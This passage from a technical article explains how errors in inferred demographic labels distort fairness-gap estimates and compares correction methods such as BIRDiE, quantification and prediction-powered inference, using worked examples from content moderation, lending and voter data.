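| Black | 2.550 | 3.263 | 1.736 | 2.272 |
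| Hispanic | 1.494 | 1.511 | 1.081 | 1.137 |
| Asian | 1.399 | 1.385 | 1.180 | 1.183 |
| Other | 1.762 | 1.768 | 1.342 | 1.386 |

After the adjustments, the inferred labels still overstate the gap for Black voters by 28% and 31%. For the other groups, the adjusted gaps are within about 5% of the true ones. The difference for Asian voters is only 1% with the first set of adjustments and practically zero with the second, though Xin and colleagues cite these figures as an example of inferred race understating a gap.

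The "Other" group shows that such agreement can be misleading. Only 20% of the people with this label belong to the group, and the classifier correctly labels only 13% of its members. Yet its raw gap is overstated by just 16%, less than the Black gap is, and its adjusted gaps are very close to the true ones. Mixing lowers the raw gap by nearly half, but errors related to the premium raise it again. These two effects may not balance in another dataset.

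The size of the Black–White error may not apply to other data either. Xin and colleagues assigned the premiums by ZIP code and the classifier also used ZIP codes, which built a strong link between errors and outcomes into the data. For decisions that depend less on location, mixing may have the larger effect. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that errors in BISG made racial gaps in small-business loan approvals look 43% smaller. The bias was greater for traditional lenders than for online ones, so BISG can distort comparisons between lenders as well as between racial groups.

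### Small groups and intersections

Labelling errors distort the measured gap more when the group is small, because even a low error rate among the many people outside the group adds many wrongly labelled people to it. The next table varies only the size of the group. Sensitivity stays at 90%, specificity at 95% and the true gap at 12 points, and errors are unrelated to the outcome, as in Case A.

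| Group's share of comments | Precision | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 10.2 points |
| 20% | 81.8% | 9.5 points |
| 5% | 48.6% | 5.8 points |
| 1% | 15.4% | 1.8 points |

For the group that makes up 1% of the population, about 85% of the people the classifier assigns to it are non-members. The group's measured rate therefore depends mainly on which non-members the classifier adds. If these errors are related to the outcome, the resulting bias can easily exceed the true difference. To reach a precision of 90% for this group, the classifier would need a specificity of 99.9%.

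Finding more of a small group's members helps much less than wrongly adding fewer non-members. For the 5% group, raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase the measured gap only from 5.8 to 6.2 points, while raising the specificity from 95% to 99% would increase it to 9.8. A website measuring a gap for a small group should therefore first look for the comments that its classifier wrongly adds to the group.

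Intersections of groups are smaller still, and each label adds its own errors. Suppose 5% of comments mention Muslims, 20% mention women, and 1% mention both. If separate classifiers detect the two identities with the same error rates as before, and their errors are independent, they find both identities in 81% of the comments that mention both. Precision is 48.6% × 81.8%, so about 40% of the comments labelled with both identities actually mention both.

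Error rates are often higher for particular intersections of demographic groups. Pipal and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 19,924 scholars in which the best tool for inferring gender from names misclassified 43% of Chinese women. Every tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) gives overall error rates from 4.6% to 86% for tools that infer gender or race from names, and up to 100% for some subgroups. If a tool never identifies anyone in a subgroup, researchers can't use its labels to measure how a model treats that subgroup.

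Labelling errors for groups defined by both race and gender can also be related to the outcome. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) tested BIFSG against the self-reported race of more than 38 million voters in six Southern states. BIFSG correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women. One reason is that many women take their husband's surname, and 13.1% of the Asian women shared a surname with a partner of another race. Excluding these women reduced the difference in accuracy between Asian men and women from 9.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

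Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35.4% of those with a White partner were Democrats, compared with 51.9% of those with an Asian partner. BIFSG often labels the women with White partners as White, so the women who remain in the imputed Asian group are more likely to be Democrats than Asian women as a whole.

Dasanaike gives a formula for the resulting bias. It is equivalent to

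bias = (true share of these women − their share among those the classifier finds) × difference in outcome

Suppose 130 of 1,000 Asian women have a husband's surname that suggests another race, and the classifier labels 15% of these women as Asian, compared with 60% of the other 870. It then correctly labels about 20 of the 130 and 522 of the 870, so the first group falls from 13% of all the Asian women to 3.6% of those correctly labelled. If the Democratic share is 15 points higher among the 870 than among the 130, the measured Democratic share for Asian women is (0.13 − 0.036) × 15, or 1.4 points, too high. This calculation leaves out women of other races whom the classifier wrongly labels as Asian.

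Even a bias that looks modest matters when the gap being measured is also small. Asian women were 5.2 points more Democratic than Asian men when race was self-reported. When race was inferred, the estimated gap was 9.4 points, even with BIRDiE, a statistical method designed to correct for errors in inferred race. The bias also varies by place. Dasanaike predicts that married surnames raise the measured Democratic share of Asian women by 3.0 to 4.1 points in Montana, Wyoming, Maine and West Virginia, but by only 0.9 points in California. Asian women in the first four states more often marry men of another race. Surveys in those states include too few Asian women to check the prediction.

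### Effects on the AUC measures

The AUC measures compare pairs of comments, so a labelling error on either comment can spoil the comparison. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines a separate AUC for each combination of groups, with the positive example from one group and the negative example from the other. These AUCs make it possible to work out how wrong labels change the three measures from Borkan and colleagues.

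If the precision is 48.6% for both toxic and harmless comments, only 24% of the pairs used for the subgroup AUC contain two comments that really belong to the group. In another 26%, neither comment does. The other half contain one comment from the group and one from outside it, so they measure BPSN or BNSP AUC instead.

The early Perspective API model, which scored harmless sentences containing "homosexual" too high, shows how misleading the result could be. Suppose that its AUC for the background was 0.97, and that an analyst had to find the relevant sentences with the attribute classifier from Case A:

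| Measure | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| BNSP AUC | 1.0 | 0.98 |

The model's main problem, its false positives, now looks much less serious. The lower subgroup AUC also makes it look as if the model has trouble telling toxic from harmless sentences within the group, although it separates them almost perfectly. A developer might respond by collecting more toxic examples about gay people, when the model should be trained on more harmless ones.

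In this example, group members in the comparison set cause hardly any of the distortion in the measured gap, because they make up only about 0.6% of that set. Their share is larger when the groups are closer in size. With the same error rates and two groups of equal size, it would be nearly 10%.

Borkan and colleagues also define an average equality gap, which compares toxic comments in the group with toxic comments elsewhere. It is one half minus the probability that a toxic comment from elsewhere scores higher than one from the group, so it is zero if neither set tends to score higher. A separate version compares harmless comments. Unlike the three AUCs, the average equality gap detects small shifts in a group's scores. If labelling errors are unrelated to the scores, they multiply this gap by p₁ + p₀ − 1, just as they do a gap in rates. It therefore can't produce a false diagnosis of the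 kind in the table, but for a small group the measured gap may be close to zero even if the true shift is large.

Wrong labels also cause problems when a developer uses them to train a fairer model. Wu and colleagues randomly flipped up to half of the group labels in the training data for an income model and a deepfake detector, both trained with existing fairness methods. As they flipped more labels, the largest difference between a group's AUC and the overall AUC on the test data grew.

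## Turning imputed scores into group estimates

Once every record has an imputed score, the analyst has to turn the scores into a rate for each group. The common methods can give very different gaps between groups from the same scores, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants from one neighbourhood, all of them Black or White. Half have surnames that score 0.8 for being Black, and 800 of these 1,000 people are Black. The other half have surnames that score 0.2, and 200 of them are Black. The lender approves 540 people in the first half (54%) and 660 in the second (66%).

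The simplest method uses hard labels:

rate for a group = approved people with the group's label / all people with the group's label

With a threshold of 0.5, everyone in the first half gets the label "Black" and everyone in the second gets "White", so the measured gap is 12 percentage points. Choosing each person's most probable group gives the same result here, but the two rules can differ when there are more than two groups. Someone who scores 0.4 for Black, 0.35 for White and 0.25 for Hispanic gets the label "Black" under the most-probable-group rule but no label under the 0.5 threshold.

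Weighting instead counts each person partly in every group:

rate for a group = Σ (score × outcome) / Σ score

The outcome is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. The Black approval rate is (0.8 × 540 + 0.2 × 660) / (0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,000), or 56.4%. The White rate is 63.6%, so the gap is 7.2 percentage points.

A third method assumes that surnames make no difference to approval among people of the same race. Each half's approval rate is then a mixture of a single Black rate b and a single White rate w:

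0.8b + 0.2w = 0.54

0.2b + 0.8w = 0.66

The solution is b = 50% and w = 70%, a gap of 20 points.

### Which gap is right

The true gap depends on how the lender makes its decisions. If it treats Black and White applicants differently but ignores surnames, the third method's assumption holds and the gap is 20 points. If it instead responds only to surnames, approving 54% of the first half and 66% of the second regardless of race, it approves 432 + 132 = 564 of the 1,000 Black applicants, and the gap is 7.2 points.

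| What the decision depends on | True gap | Hard labels | Weighting | Solving for the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, not surname | 20 | 12 | 7.2 | 20 |
| Surname, not race | 7.2 | 12 | 7.2 | 20 |

The lender's records look the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which gap is right. Someone has to find out the race of some applicants or know how the lender decides.

In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) state the two assumptions in general form. Weighting requires that the outcome be independent of race among people with the same surname, place of residence and other recorded characteristics. Solving for the rates requires that the outcome be independent of surname among people with the same race, place and characteristics. Party registration fits the second assumption better, because in the same area, White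 voters named Smith and White voters named Thomas probably have similar politics, but Black and White voters named Smith often don't.

A manager who reads résumés on paper is closer to the first case, because the manager sees names and addresses but not race. If the employer removes the names, the second assumption becomes more plausible.

Weighting also has an advantage when the decision comes from a model. Chen and colleagues point out that the assumption behind weighting holds automatically if the attribute classifier uses every input that the audited model uses, because race can affect the model's output only through those inputs. The scores must then be the exact probabilities given all those inputs, which is stricter than calibration. In the earlier example of 100 harmless comments, calibrated scores still hid a 32-point gap because the classifier had missed differences between the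 texts.

### Why weighting and thresholding err

Chen and colleagues derive the error that remains in a weighted rate even with unlimited data:

bias = − average covariance of membership and outcome, given the predictors / group's share of the population

The covariance measures whether group members do better or worse than other people with the same predictors. In the example where the decision depends on race, 40% of the people in the first half are both Black and approved. If race and approval were unrelated within that half, 0.8 × 54% = 43.2% would be, so the covariance is −0.032. It is the same in the second half. Dividing by the Black share of the population, 0.5, and reversing the sign gives a bias of +6.4 points, so weighting gives an estimate of 56.4% instead of 50%.

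Weighting therefore understates a gap if the disadvantaged group does worse than other people with the same predictors, and overstates it if the group does better. In the earlier two-neighbourhood example, the lender favoured disadvantaged applicants within each neighbourhood, and the true gap was 10 points. Weighting would give 18.4 points, which is much closer than the 46 points from hard labels.

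The error from thresholding has two sources. The formula that Chen and colleagues give for it simplifies to

bias = (1 − precision) × Δ₁ − (1 − sensitivity) × Δ₂

Here Δ₁ is the outcome rate of non-members who get the label, minus the outcome rate of correctly labelled members. Δ₂ is the outcome rate of members who don't get the label, minus that same rate for correctly labelled members. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and shrinks the first term, but it also leaves more members unlabelled, which lowers sensitivity and enlarges the second.

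Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 with known applicant race. The public data contain no names, so they used the racial make-up of each applicant's census tract as the scores. Thresholding overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them.

Thresholding underestimated approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants, mainly because it labelled applicants "Black" or "Hispanic" only in tracts where that group was a large majority. Members of these groups were less likely to get a loan in those tracts than elsewhere. Weighting overestimated their approval rates because most people lived in tracts where White applicants were more likely to get a loan than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

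As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement tended to grow. The errors were smaller at 0.5 partly because the two terms in the formula offset each other, which may not happen in other data, so this result doesn't make 0.5 a good general choice. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas, thresholding could err in either direction, and weighting gave estimates that were only slightly too low.

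### Estimating group shares directly

An analyst who only wants a group rate doesn't need to know which individuals belong to the group. It is enough to know the group's share among the approved applicants and among the rejected ones:

approval rate = (share among approved × number approved) / (share among approved × number approved + share among rejected × number rejected)

Estimating what share of people belong to each group is called quantification. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) applies it to fairness audits and shows that its two simplest forms are thresholding, which counts the hard labels, and weighting, which adds up the scores.

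A better form corrects the count for the attribute classifier's known error rates:

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the lender example, 540 of the 1,200 approved applicants, or 45%, get the label "Black". Sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, so the corrected share is (0.45 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 41.7%, or 500 people. Among the 800 rejected applicants, the same correction changes the share from 57.5% to 62.5%, or 500 people. The Black approval rate is therefore 500 out of 1,000, which is correct if decisions depend on race.

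If decisions depend on surname, the classifier's error rates differ by outcome. Its sensitivity is 77% among approved Black applicants and 84% among rejected ones, so a correction that assumes 80% for both would be wrong. Fabris and colleagues avoid this by training separate models on the approved and rejected parts of the annotated subset.

Their most successful method is called SLD after its inventors, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker. It estimates a group's share from the scores, adjusts every score to fit that share, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. Both SLD and the corrected count allow a group's share to differ between the annotated subset and the other records, but assume that its members look alike in both. For example, women may be rarer among the unlabelled applicants, but they must still resemble the women in the annotated subset.

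Fabris and colleagues compared the methods on American census records, records of criminal defendants in Florida (the COMPAS data) and records of a Taiwanese bank's customers. They grouped people by sex in the census and bank data and by race in the COMPAS data. In one test, they changed a group's share among the approved or rejected records. In another, they left the shares unchanged and varied the size of the annotated subset.

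| Average error in the gap, in points | Census, changed | COMPAS, changed | Bank, changed | Census, same | COMPAS, same | Bank, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 38.2 | 54.1 | 34.5 | 12.0 | 35.3 | 17.7 |
| Weighting | 29.9 | 33.7 | 32.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| SLD | 5.5 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Reusing the annotated subset's shares | 39.7 | 34.9 | 33.4 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

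SLD was by far the best of these methods when the group shares changed. But the changes were extreme. In the census data, the gap in the annotated subset was about 30 points, while the gap to be estimated ranged from −70 to +90. When nothing changed, SLD was worse than weighting, and weighting was no better than assuming that the unlabelled records had the same group shares as the annotated ones. An analyst with a random annotated subset therefore has little reason to use SLD. It is more useful when the subset is old or comes from another population, provided that each group's features have the same distribution in the subset and the unlabelled records.

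Weighting did well in the second test partly because the separate models for approved and rejected records took the outcome into account. Most weighted estimates use a single model for both.

### Putting the outcome into the scores

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, add the outcome to the formula for BISG. For a person with surname s, area g and outcome y,

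P(r | s, g, y) ∝ P(r | g, y) × P(s | r)

The sign ∝ means that the analyst divides by the total over all racial groups, so each person's probabilities add up to 1. The new factor, P(r | g, y), is group r's share of the people in the area who had that outcome. Census tables don't contain it, so the analyst needs some records with known race from the same lender or a similar source.

Because an area may have few such records, the method combines them with census counts. Suppose the census counts 300 Black and 700 White residents, and the analyst gives these counts a weight of 0.1, so that they count as 30 and 70 people. If 20 Black and 10 White rejected applicants have known race, the estimated Black share of rejected applicants in the area is (30 + 20) / (100 + 30), or 38%. An area without any labelled records keeps its census shares. A second version of the method trains an ordinary classifier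 on the BISG scores, the outcome and other information such as income.

The analyst then puts the average scores of the approved and the rejected applicants into the approval-rate formula above. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues prove that this gives the right rates exactly when the average score for each outcome equals the group's true share among people with that outcome, even if individual scores are wrong.

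They tested the second version on 1.46 million mortgage records from five eastern states, and it estimated approval rates more accurately than BISG for all four groups they studied. On about 200,000 North Carolina voters, the first version estimated the racial make-up of each party almost perfectly. However, they trained on half of the voters and 70% of the mortgage records, and an analyst who knew the race of that many borrowers, about a million, could calculate the gap directly. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of better scores, because they used weighting for the BISG scores and their own formula for the new ones.

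### Modelling outcome and race together

BIRDiE, the method that McCartan and colleagues introduced, needs no labelled records. It builds on the third method in the lender example. Real data contain thousands of surnames, so there are far more equations than unknown rates. Solving them directly can produce impossible results such as a negative approval rate, so BIRDiE fits a statistical model instead:

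1. Start with the BISG scores and a first guess at each group's approval rate.
2. Multiply each person's BISG score for a group by the estimated probability that a member of that group would get the person's outcome, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Recalculate the approval rates with these updated scores as weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rates stop changing.

In the lender example, the first guess could be the weighted rates, 56.4% and 63.6%. An approved applicant with a score of 0.8 for Black then gets an updated score of 0.8 × 0.564 / (0.8 × 0.564 + 0.2 × 0.636), or 0.78. If the same applicant had been denied, the score would rise to 0.83. The estimated gap grows from 7.2 points to 11.8 after one round and 14.7 after two, and it eventually approaches 20.

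The analyst must also decide how much the rates can vary by place. The model can use a single rate per group everywhere, a separate rate in every area, or a compromise that pulls the estimates for small areas towards the overall rate. McCartan and colleagues generally recommend the compromise, because separate rates are unreliable in areas with few people.

In a test on North Carolina voters, the true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular existing method estimated it at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5.

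BIRDiE's assumption fails if an employer discriminates by name or a campaign uses surnames to decide which voters to contact. It can also fail because racial categories are broad. For example, among Asian Americans, surnames indicate national origin, which is related to income and other outcomes. The error Dasanaike found for Asian women is another example, since those with a White husband's surname were less likely to be Democrats.

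Location can also distort group estimates. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes two remedies. The analyst can let approval rates vary by place, or leave out the address and calculate scores from surnames alone. The surname-only method still approaches the right answer as the data grow, but individual estimates are noisier.

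### The test on 19,998 voters

The study by Pipal and colleagues compares several of these methods on the same people. For the voters, they used three language models and seven versions of older tools. The tools that give probabilities allowed them to compare weighting and BIRDiE with hard labels. The true gap in Democratic registration was 52.9 points, and these are the estimates from three sets of BISG scores:

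| Information in the scores | Hard labels | Weighting | BIRDiE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 19.5 | 10.3 | 55.8 |
| Surname and county | 23.1 | 16.2 | 54.1 |
| Surname and census tract | 28.9 | 22.2 | 54.9 |

Across all the tools, weighting understated the gap by 58% to 81% and hard labels by 36% to 65%, while BIRDiE missed by only 1.2 to 2.9 points. The age gap was 4.3 years, but the estimates from the census-tract scores were 1.6 years with hard labels, 1.0 with weighting and 3.8 with BIRDiE.

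Weighting did worst on party registration because Black and White voters with the same surname and address still tend to register differently. The lender example shows why weighting can do worse than hard labels. The people with the hard label "Black" are 80% Black. The weighted group takes 80% of its weight from the first half and 20% from the second, so it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% Black. With surnames alone, Black voters in the study had an average score for "Black" of 0.31, so most of their weight went to other groups.

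Analysts often recommend weighting because it keeps the uncertainty in the scores and its bias has only one source. It can also estimate a group's size accurately. In a sample of voters, weighting by the scores of pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files, put the Black share within 0.3 points of the true 25%. This accuracy was partly luck, because the researchers had sampled equal numbers of White, Black and Hispanic voters. When they reweighted the sample to match the state's voter file, the same method overestimated the Black share by 5.6 points.

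The reweighting hardly changed the conclusions about party registration. Hard labels understated the gap by 25% to 63%, weighting understated it by 58% to 82%, and BIRDiE stayed within 4.4 points.

BIRDiE's accuracy depended on how it treated counties. The estimates in the table assume the same rates in every county. With surname scores, letting the rates vary by county made the estimated gap 9 to 12 points too small, probably because the typical county had fewer than 80 voters in the sample. With census-tract scores, every version was within 2.3 points of the true gap. An analyst who doesn't know the true gap can still compare the versions. If they differ widely, none deserves much trust, but close agreement doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

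Pipal and colleagues could run only a limited test of BIRDiE's assumption. Among voters of the same race and county, they found no clear relationship between party or age and how strongly a surname suggested that someone was Black. But surnames varied little on this measure within each race, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship.

### Models that refuse to label people

Language models add another source of error because they can decline to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to label 21% of the voters and answered "Unknown" for another 29%. It labelled 82% of the Hispanic voters but only 33% of the White voters and 25% of the Black voters. Counting its labels puts the Black share of the sample at 9.7% instead of 25%.

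Haiku was 89.3% accurate on the voters it labelled, slightly below pyethnicity's 90.0% on the same voters. When the researchers kept only pyethnicity's most confident labels, leaving out as many people as Haiku had, pyethnicity's accuracy rose to 94.1%.

Pipal and colleagues divide the error in a measured gap into two parts:

total error = (measured gap − true gap among labelled people) + (true gap among labelled people − true gap among everyone)

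Some of the error in a group estimate comes from wrong labels, and the rest comes from selection, the choice of whom to label. Selection caused 4.4 of the 6.0 years of error in Haiku's age gap but 4.2 of the 19.1 points of error for party registration, so the same missing labels can cause a much larger share of the error for one outcome than for another.

Leaving out the two kinds of non-answer would have opposite effects on the age gap. Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" averaged 55.0 years old, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, and leaving out everyone with this answer would widen the true gap by 3.4 years. The Black voters it refused to label were younger, averaging 47.5, and leaving out everyone it refused to label would narrow the gap by 1.3 years. Reweighting the remaining voters by race cannot correct this, because Haiku's responses depended on age within each race.

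The wording of the request also changed whom Haiku labelled. In a trial with 200 names, saying that the labels were for aggregate research raised the share it labelled from 50% to 82%, but accuracy on the labelled names fell from 80% to 61%. Asking for "ethnic or cultural background" instead reduced the share to 1%. In another trial, adding the voter's county reduced the share labelled from 54% to 31%, although county is useful evidence about race. Two analysts using the same model on the same people could therefore get different gaps just because they phrased the question differently.

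The researchers also tried treating a language model's answer, including a refusal, as extra evidence for updating the BISG scores, which keeps everyone in the sample. This raised the accuracy of the most probable label from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%, but BIRDiE's estimates of the party gap did not improve. One likely reason is that the language model uses the same surname as BISG, so the update counts that evidence twice and makes the scores too confident.

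Recalibrating the BISG scores against the voters' reported race raised accuracy to 77.4% without a language model, but BIRDiE's error in estimating the party gap grew from 2.0 to 10.3 points.

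## Correcting and bounding estimates with the annotated subset

An analyst with an annotated subset can ignore the attribute classifier and calculate the gap from the annotated records alone. If raters annotated a random sample, this estimate is right on average no matter how many mistakes the classifier makes, so imputed labels are only worth using if they make the estimate more precise. TeBlunthuis and colleagues included this annotations-only estimate in all their simulations, and it was always accurate on average, though less precise than the best corrections. They advise researchers to annotate first and to use a classifier only if the annotations aren't enough to answer the question.

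In Cases A and B, where the true false positive rates are 20% and 8%, raters who check a random 4,000 of the 100,000 harmless comments will find about 200 that mention Muslims. The standard error of the false positive rate for this group is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. The 3,800 comments in the comparison group add almost no uncertainty, so a 95% interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 18 points. This is strong evidence of a gap, but its size remains uncertain. The classifier's labels for the other 96,000 comments could narrow the interval if the analyst can correct for the errors in them.

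### Inverting the confusion matrix

A correction for the classifier's known error rates, like the one in the lender example, can start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often members of each true group get each label. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, give a formula for any number of groups, which in terms of counts is

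true counts = (Tᵀ)⁻¹ × labelled counts

Each row of the matrix T gives the shares of one true group's members that receive each label. The analyst applies the formula to the removed comments and to the kept ones, then divides to get each group's removal rate.

With two groups, this amounts to solving one equation. In Case B, the filter removed 8,600 harmless comments, and the classifier labelled 2,040 of them as mentioning Muslims. The classifier's sensitivity is 90%, and it wrongly includes 5% of other comments. If m of the removed comments really mention Muslims, then

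0.90 × m + 0.05 × (8,600 − m) = 2,040

The solution is m = 1,894. The same calculation for all 100,000 comments correctly gives a group size of 5,000, so the corrected false positive rate is 1,894 / 5,000, or 37.9%, compared with a true rate of 20%. The correction increases the estimated gap from 14.8 points to 30.8, while the true gap is 12.

The correction made the estimate worse because the equation assumes that the classifier wrongly includes 5% of the removed comments from outside the group, when it actually includes 15%. The equation therefore counts the extra false labels as real mentions. In Case A the assumption is true, and the same method gives exactly 20%.

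The website can fix this by measuring the error rates separately for removed and kept comments. For the removed ones, the equation becomes

0.90 × m + 0.15 × (8,600 − m) = 2,040

which gives m = 1,000 and a false positive rate of 20%.

The website can also use the annotated subset to check whether it needs separate error rates for removed and kept comments. Among the subset's comments from outside the group, the classifier wrongly assigns 15% of the roughly 304 removed ones and 4% of the roughly 3,496 kept ones to the group. This difference is more than five times its standard error, so the website would notice it. With only 400 annotated comments, the difference would be less than twice its standard error, and the website could easily miss it.

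### Likelihood adjustment

TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend a method that estimates the outcome rates and the classifier's errors together. In an audit, it uses the following formula for each record without an annotation:

P(decision, label) = Σ P(decision | group) × P(label | group, decision) × P(group)

The sum runs over the possible true groups. An annotated record contributes only the term for its known group. Software then finds the rates that make all the observed decisions, labels and annotations most probable.

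The first factor contains the rates the auditor wants. The second, the error model, describes how the classifier labels members of each group. Because the error model includes the decision, it allows for the errors in Case B. Without the decision, it would again rely on the assumption that failed above.

With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, no special software is necessary. The website sorts the 4,000 annotated comments by the filter's decision and the classifier's label, and counts how many in each cell mention Muslims. In Case B it would find about these numbers:

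| | Labelled as mentioning Muslims | Labelled as not mentioning them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 36 of 82 | 4 of 262 |
| Kept | 144 of 288 | 16 of 3,368 |

It then applies these shares to the full collection. Of the removed comments, 36/82 of the 2,040 with the label and 4/262 of the 6,560 without it should mention Muslims, which gives 996 removed comments about Muslims. The second row gives 4,005 kept comments about Muslims, so the false positive rate is 19.9%. The difference from 20% is due to rounding. The estimate of how many removed comments the classifier missed rests on only four annotated comments.

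TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested likelihood adjustment on Civil Comments, but with toxicity as the imputed variable. They compared Perspective API's toxicity labels with the raters' labels for the 448,000 comments that have identity labels. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment as toxic if the comment had a racial or ethnic identity label.

These errors changed the results of two regressions. In the first, which predicted whether a comment had an identity label, Perspective's toxicity labels hid a direct association between identity labels and the number of likes. In the second, which predicted toxicity, Perspective's labels produced a small negative effect of likes that did not appear with the raters' labels. TeBlunthuis and colleagues report that the adjustment, which used the raters' toxicity labels for a random 10,000 comments, worked in both.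 The first regression is closer to a fairness audit with missing identity labels because the imputed variable is a predictor.

The simulations used classifiers with an accuracy of 72% to 74% and between 100 and 400 annotations. In one scenario, the errors in an imputed predictor depended on the outcome, and the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign. Likelihood adjustment and multiple imputation were both right on average. Multiple imputation fills in the missing labels many times at random and pools the results, and its estimates varied more. A method that relied only on summary figures, such as the classifier's precision, remained biased.

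Likelihood adjustment can still fail if the error model leaves out something that affects the classifier's mistakes. This can't happen in the simple table above, because the website estimates a separate share for every cell. An audit that also adjusts for age, location and income has too many cells to estimate each share separately, so it must assume a particular form for the errors.

### Prediction-powered inference

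Another approach is to measure the bias in the imputed estimate without modelling the errors that cause it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this method mainly for missing outcomes. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, develop a version that also works when predictors such as group membership are missing. For a removal rate, the formula is

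corrected rate = imputed rate elsewhere + (true rate in the subset − imputed rate in the subset)

The imputed rate is the removal rate among comments that the classifier assigns to the group. "Elsewhere" means the records without annotations. The term in brackets estimates how far the imputed rate is from the true rate.

In Case B, the imputed rate elsewhere is about 22.05%. Suppose the filter removed 43 of the 200 annotated comments that mention Muslims (21.50%) and 87 of the 370 annotated comments that the classifier put in the group (23.51%). The corrected rate is 22.05% + (21.50% − 23.51%) = 20.04%.

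The terms can also be arranged in a different order:

corrected rate = true rate in the subset + λ × (imputed rate elsewhere − imputed rate in the subset)

With λ = 1, this is the same formula. The imputed rate is lower elsewhere than in the subset, which suggests that the subset happens to contain too many removed comments, so the formula lowers the subset's rate of 21.50%. With λ = 0, the analyst ignores the classifier.

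Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, choose λ from the data. For a simple average, the best value is

λ = Cov(true value, imputed value) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(imputed value))

where n is the number of annotated records and N the number of others. The value is close to zero if the imputed labels say little about the true ones. For the group's removal rate in Case B, the best λ is about 0.84, and the example above gives 20.3%.

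Kluger and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or redrawing the records at random many times and repeating the estimate. They illustrate the method with a regression of house prices on income, road density and the brightness of lights at night. Only 1,500 of 40,000 records had true measurements of all the variables, and the rest had road density and brightness predicted from satellite images. Treating the predictions as true measurements consistently overestimated the coefficient for brightness. Using only the 1,500 complete records gave the right coefficient on average, but the estimates varied so much that some were less accurate than the biased ones. The corrected estimate was approximately unbiased and varied less. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) applies the same idea to fairness gaps when most records lack group labels.

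Angelopoulos and colleagues say that their tuned intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but this guarantee holds only for large samples, and analysts need the method most when they have few annotations. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *No Free Lunch* that, in small samples, the error from estimating λ on the same few annotations can outweigh the benefit of the extra records.

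For normally distributed data, tuning λ helps only if the correlation between true and imputed values exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 annotated records and 0.07 for 200. Mani and colleagues also show that choosing λ and calculating the estimate from the same records slightly biases the estimate and makes the intervals too narrow. Splitting the records in half removes the bias but raises the threshold for 20 records to 0.35.

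### How much the imputed labels add

The next table compares standard errors, in percentage points, for the group's false positive rate when 4,000 randomly selected comments are annotated. The calculations treat the supply of scored comments as unlimited.

| Method | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated subset alone | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Confusion matrix, same error rates for all comments | 0.9 | biased by 17.9 points |
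| Confusion matrix, separate rates for removed and kept | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Likelihood adjustment with the four cells | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Prediction-powered, counts corrected separately, λ = 1 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Prediction-powered, counts corrected separately, tuned | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Prediction-powered, rate corrected directly, λ = 1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Prediction-powered, rate corrected directly, tuned | 1.8 | 2.2 |

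"Counts corrected separately" means the analyst corrects the group's number of comments and its number of removed comments, then divides the second by the first. In Case B, without tuning, this is less precise than ignoring the classifier. The confusion matrix with separate error rates is also less precise than ignoring the classifier in this case, because the website has to estimate some of those rates from few comments.

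In Case B, even the best methods reduce the standard error only from 2.8 to 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the group's rate then extends about 4.3 points on each side of the estimate instead of 5.5. The website would get the same improvement by annotating about 6,700 comments instead of 4,000, so imputation saves it about 2,700 annotations. This saving may not cover the cost of building and checking a classifier. Scoring millions more comments wouldn't help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of annotations.

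The website could gain more by using the classifier to choose which comments to annotate. If it annotated 1,000 random comments from each of the four cells in the likelihood table, instead of 4,000 from the whole collection, the standard error in Case B would fall to about 1.1 points. This is a form of enriched sampling. The website can weight the results correctly because it knows each cell's size.

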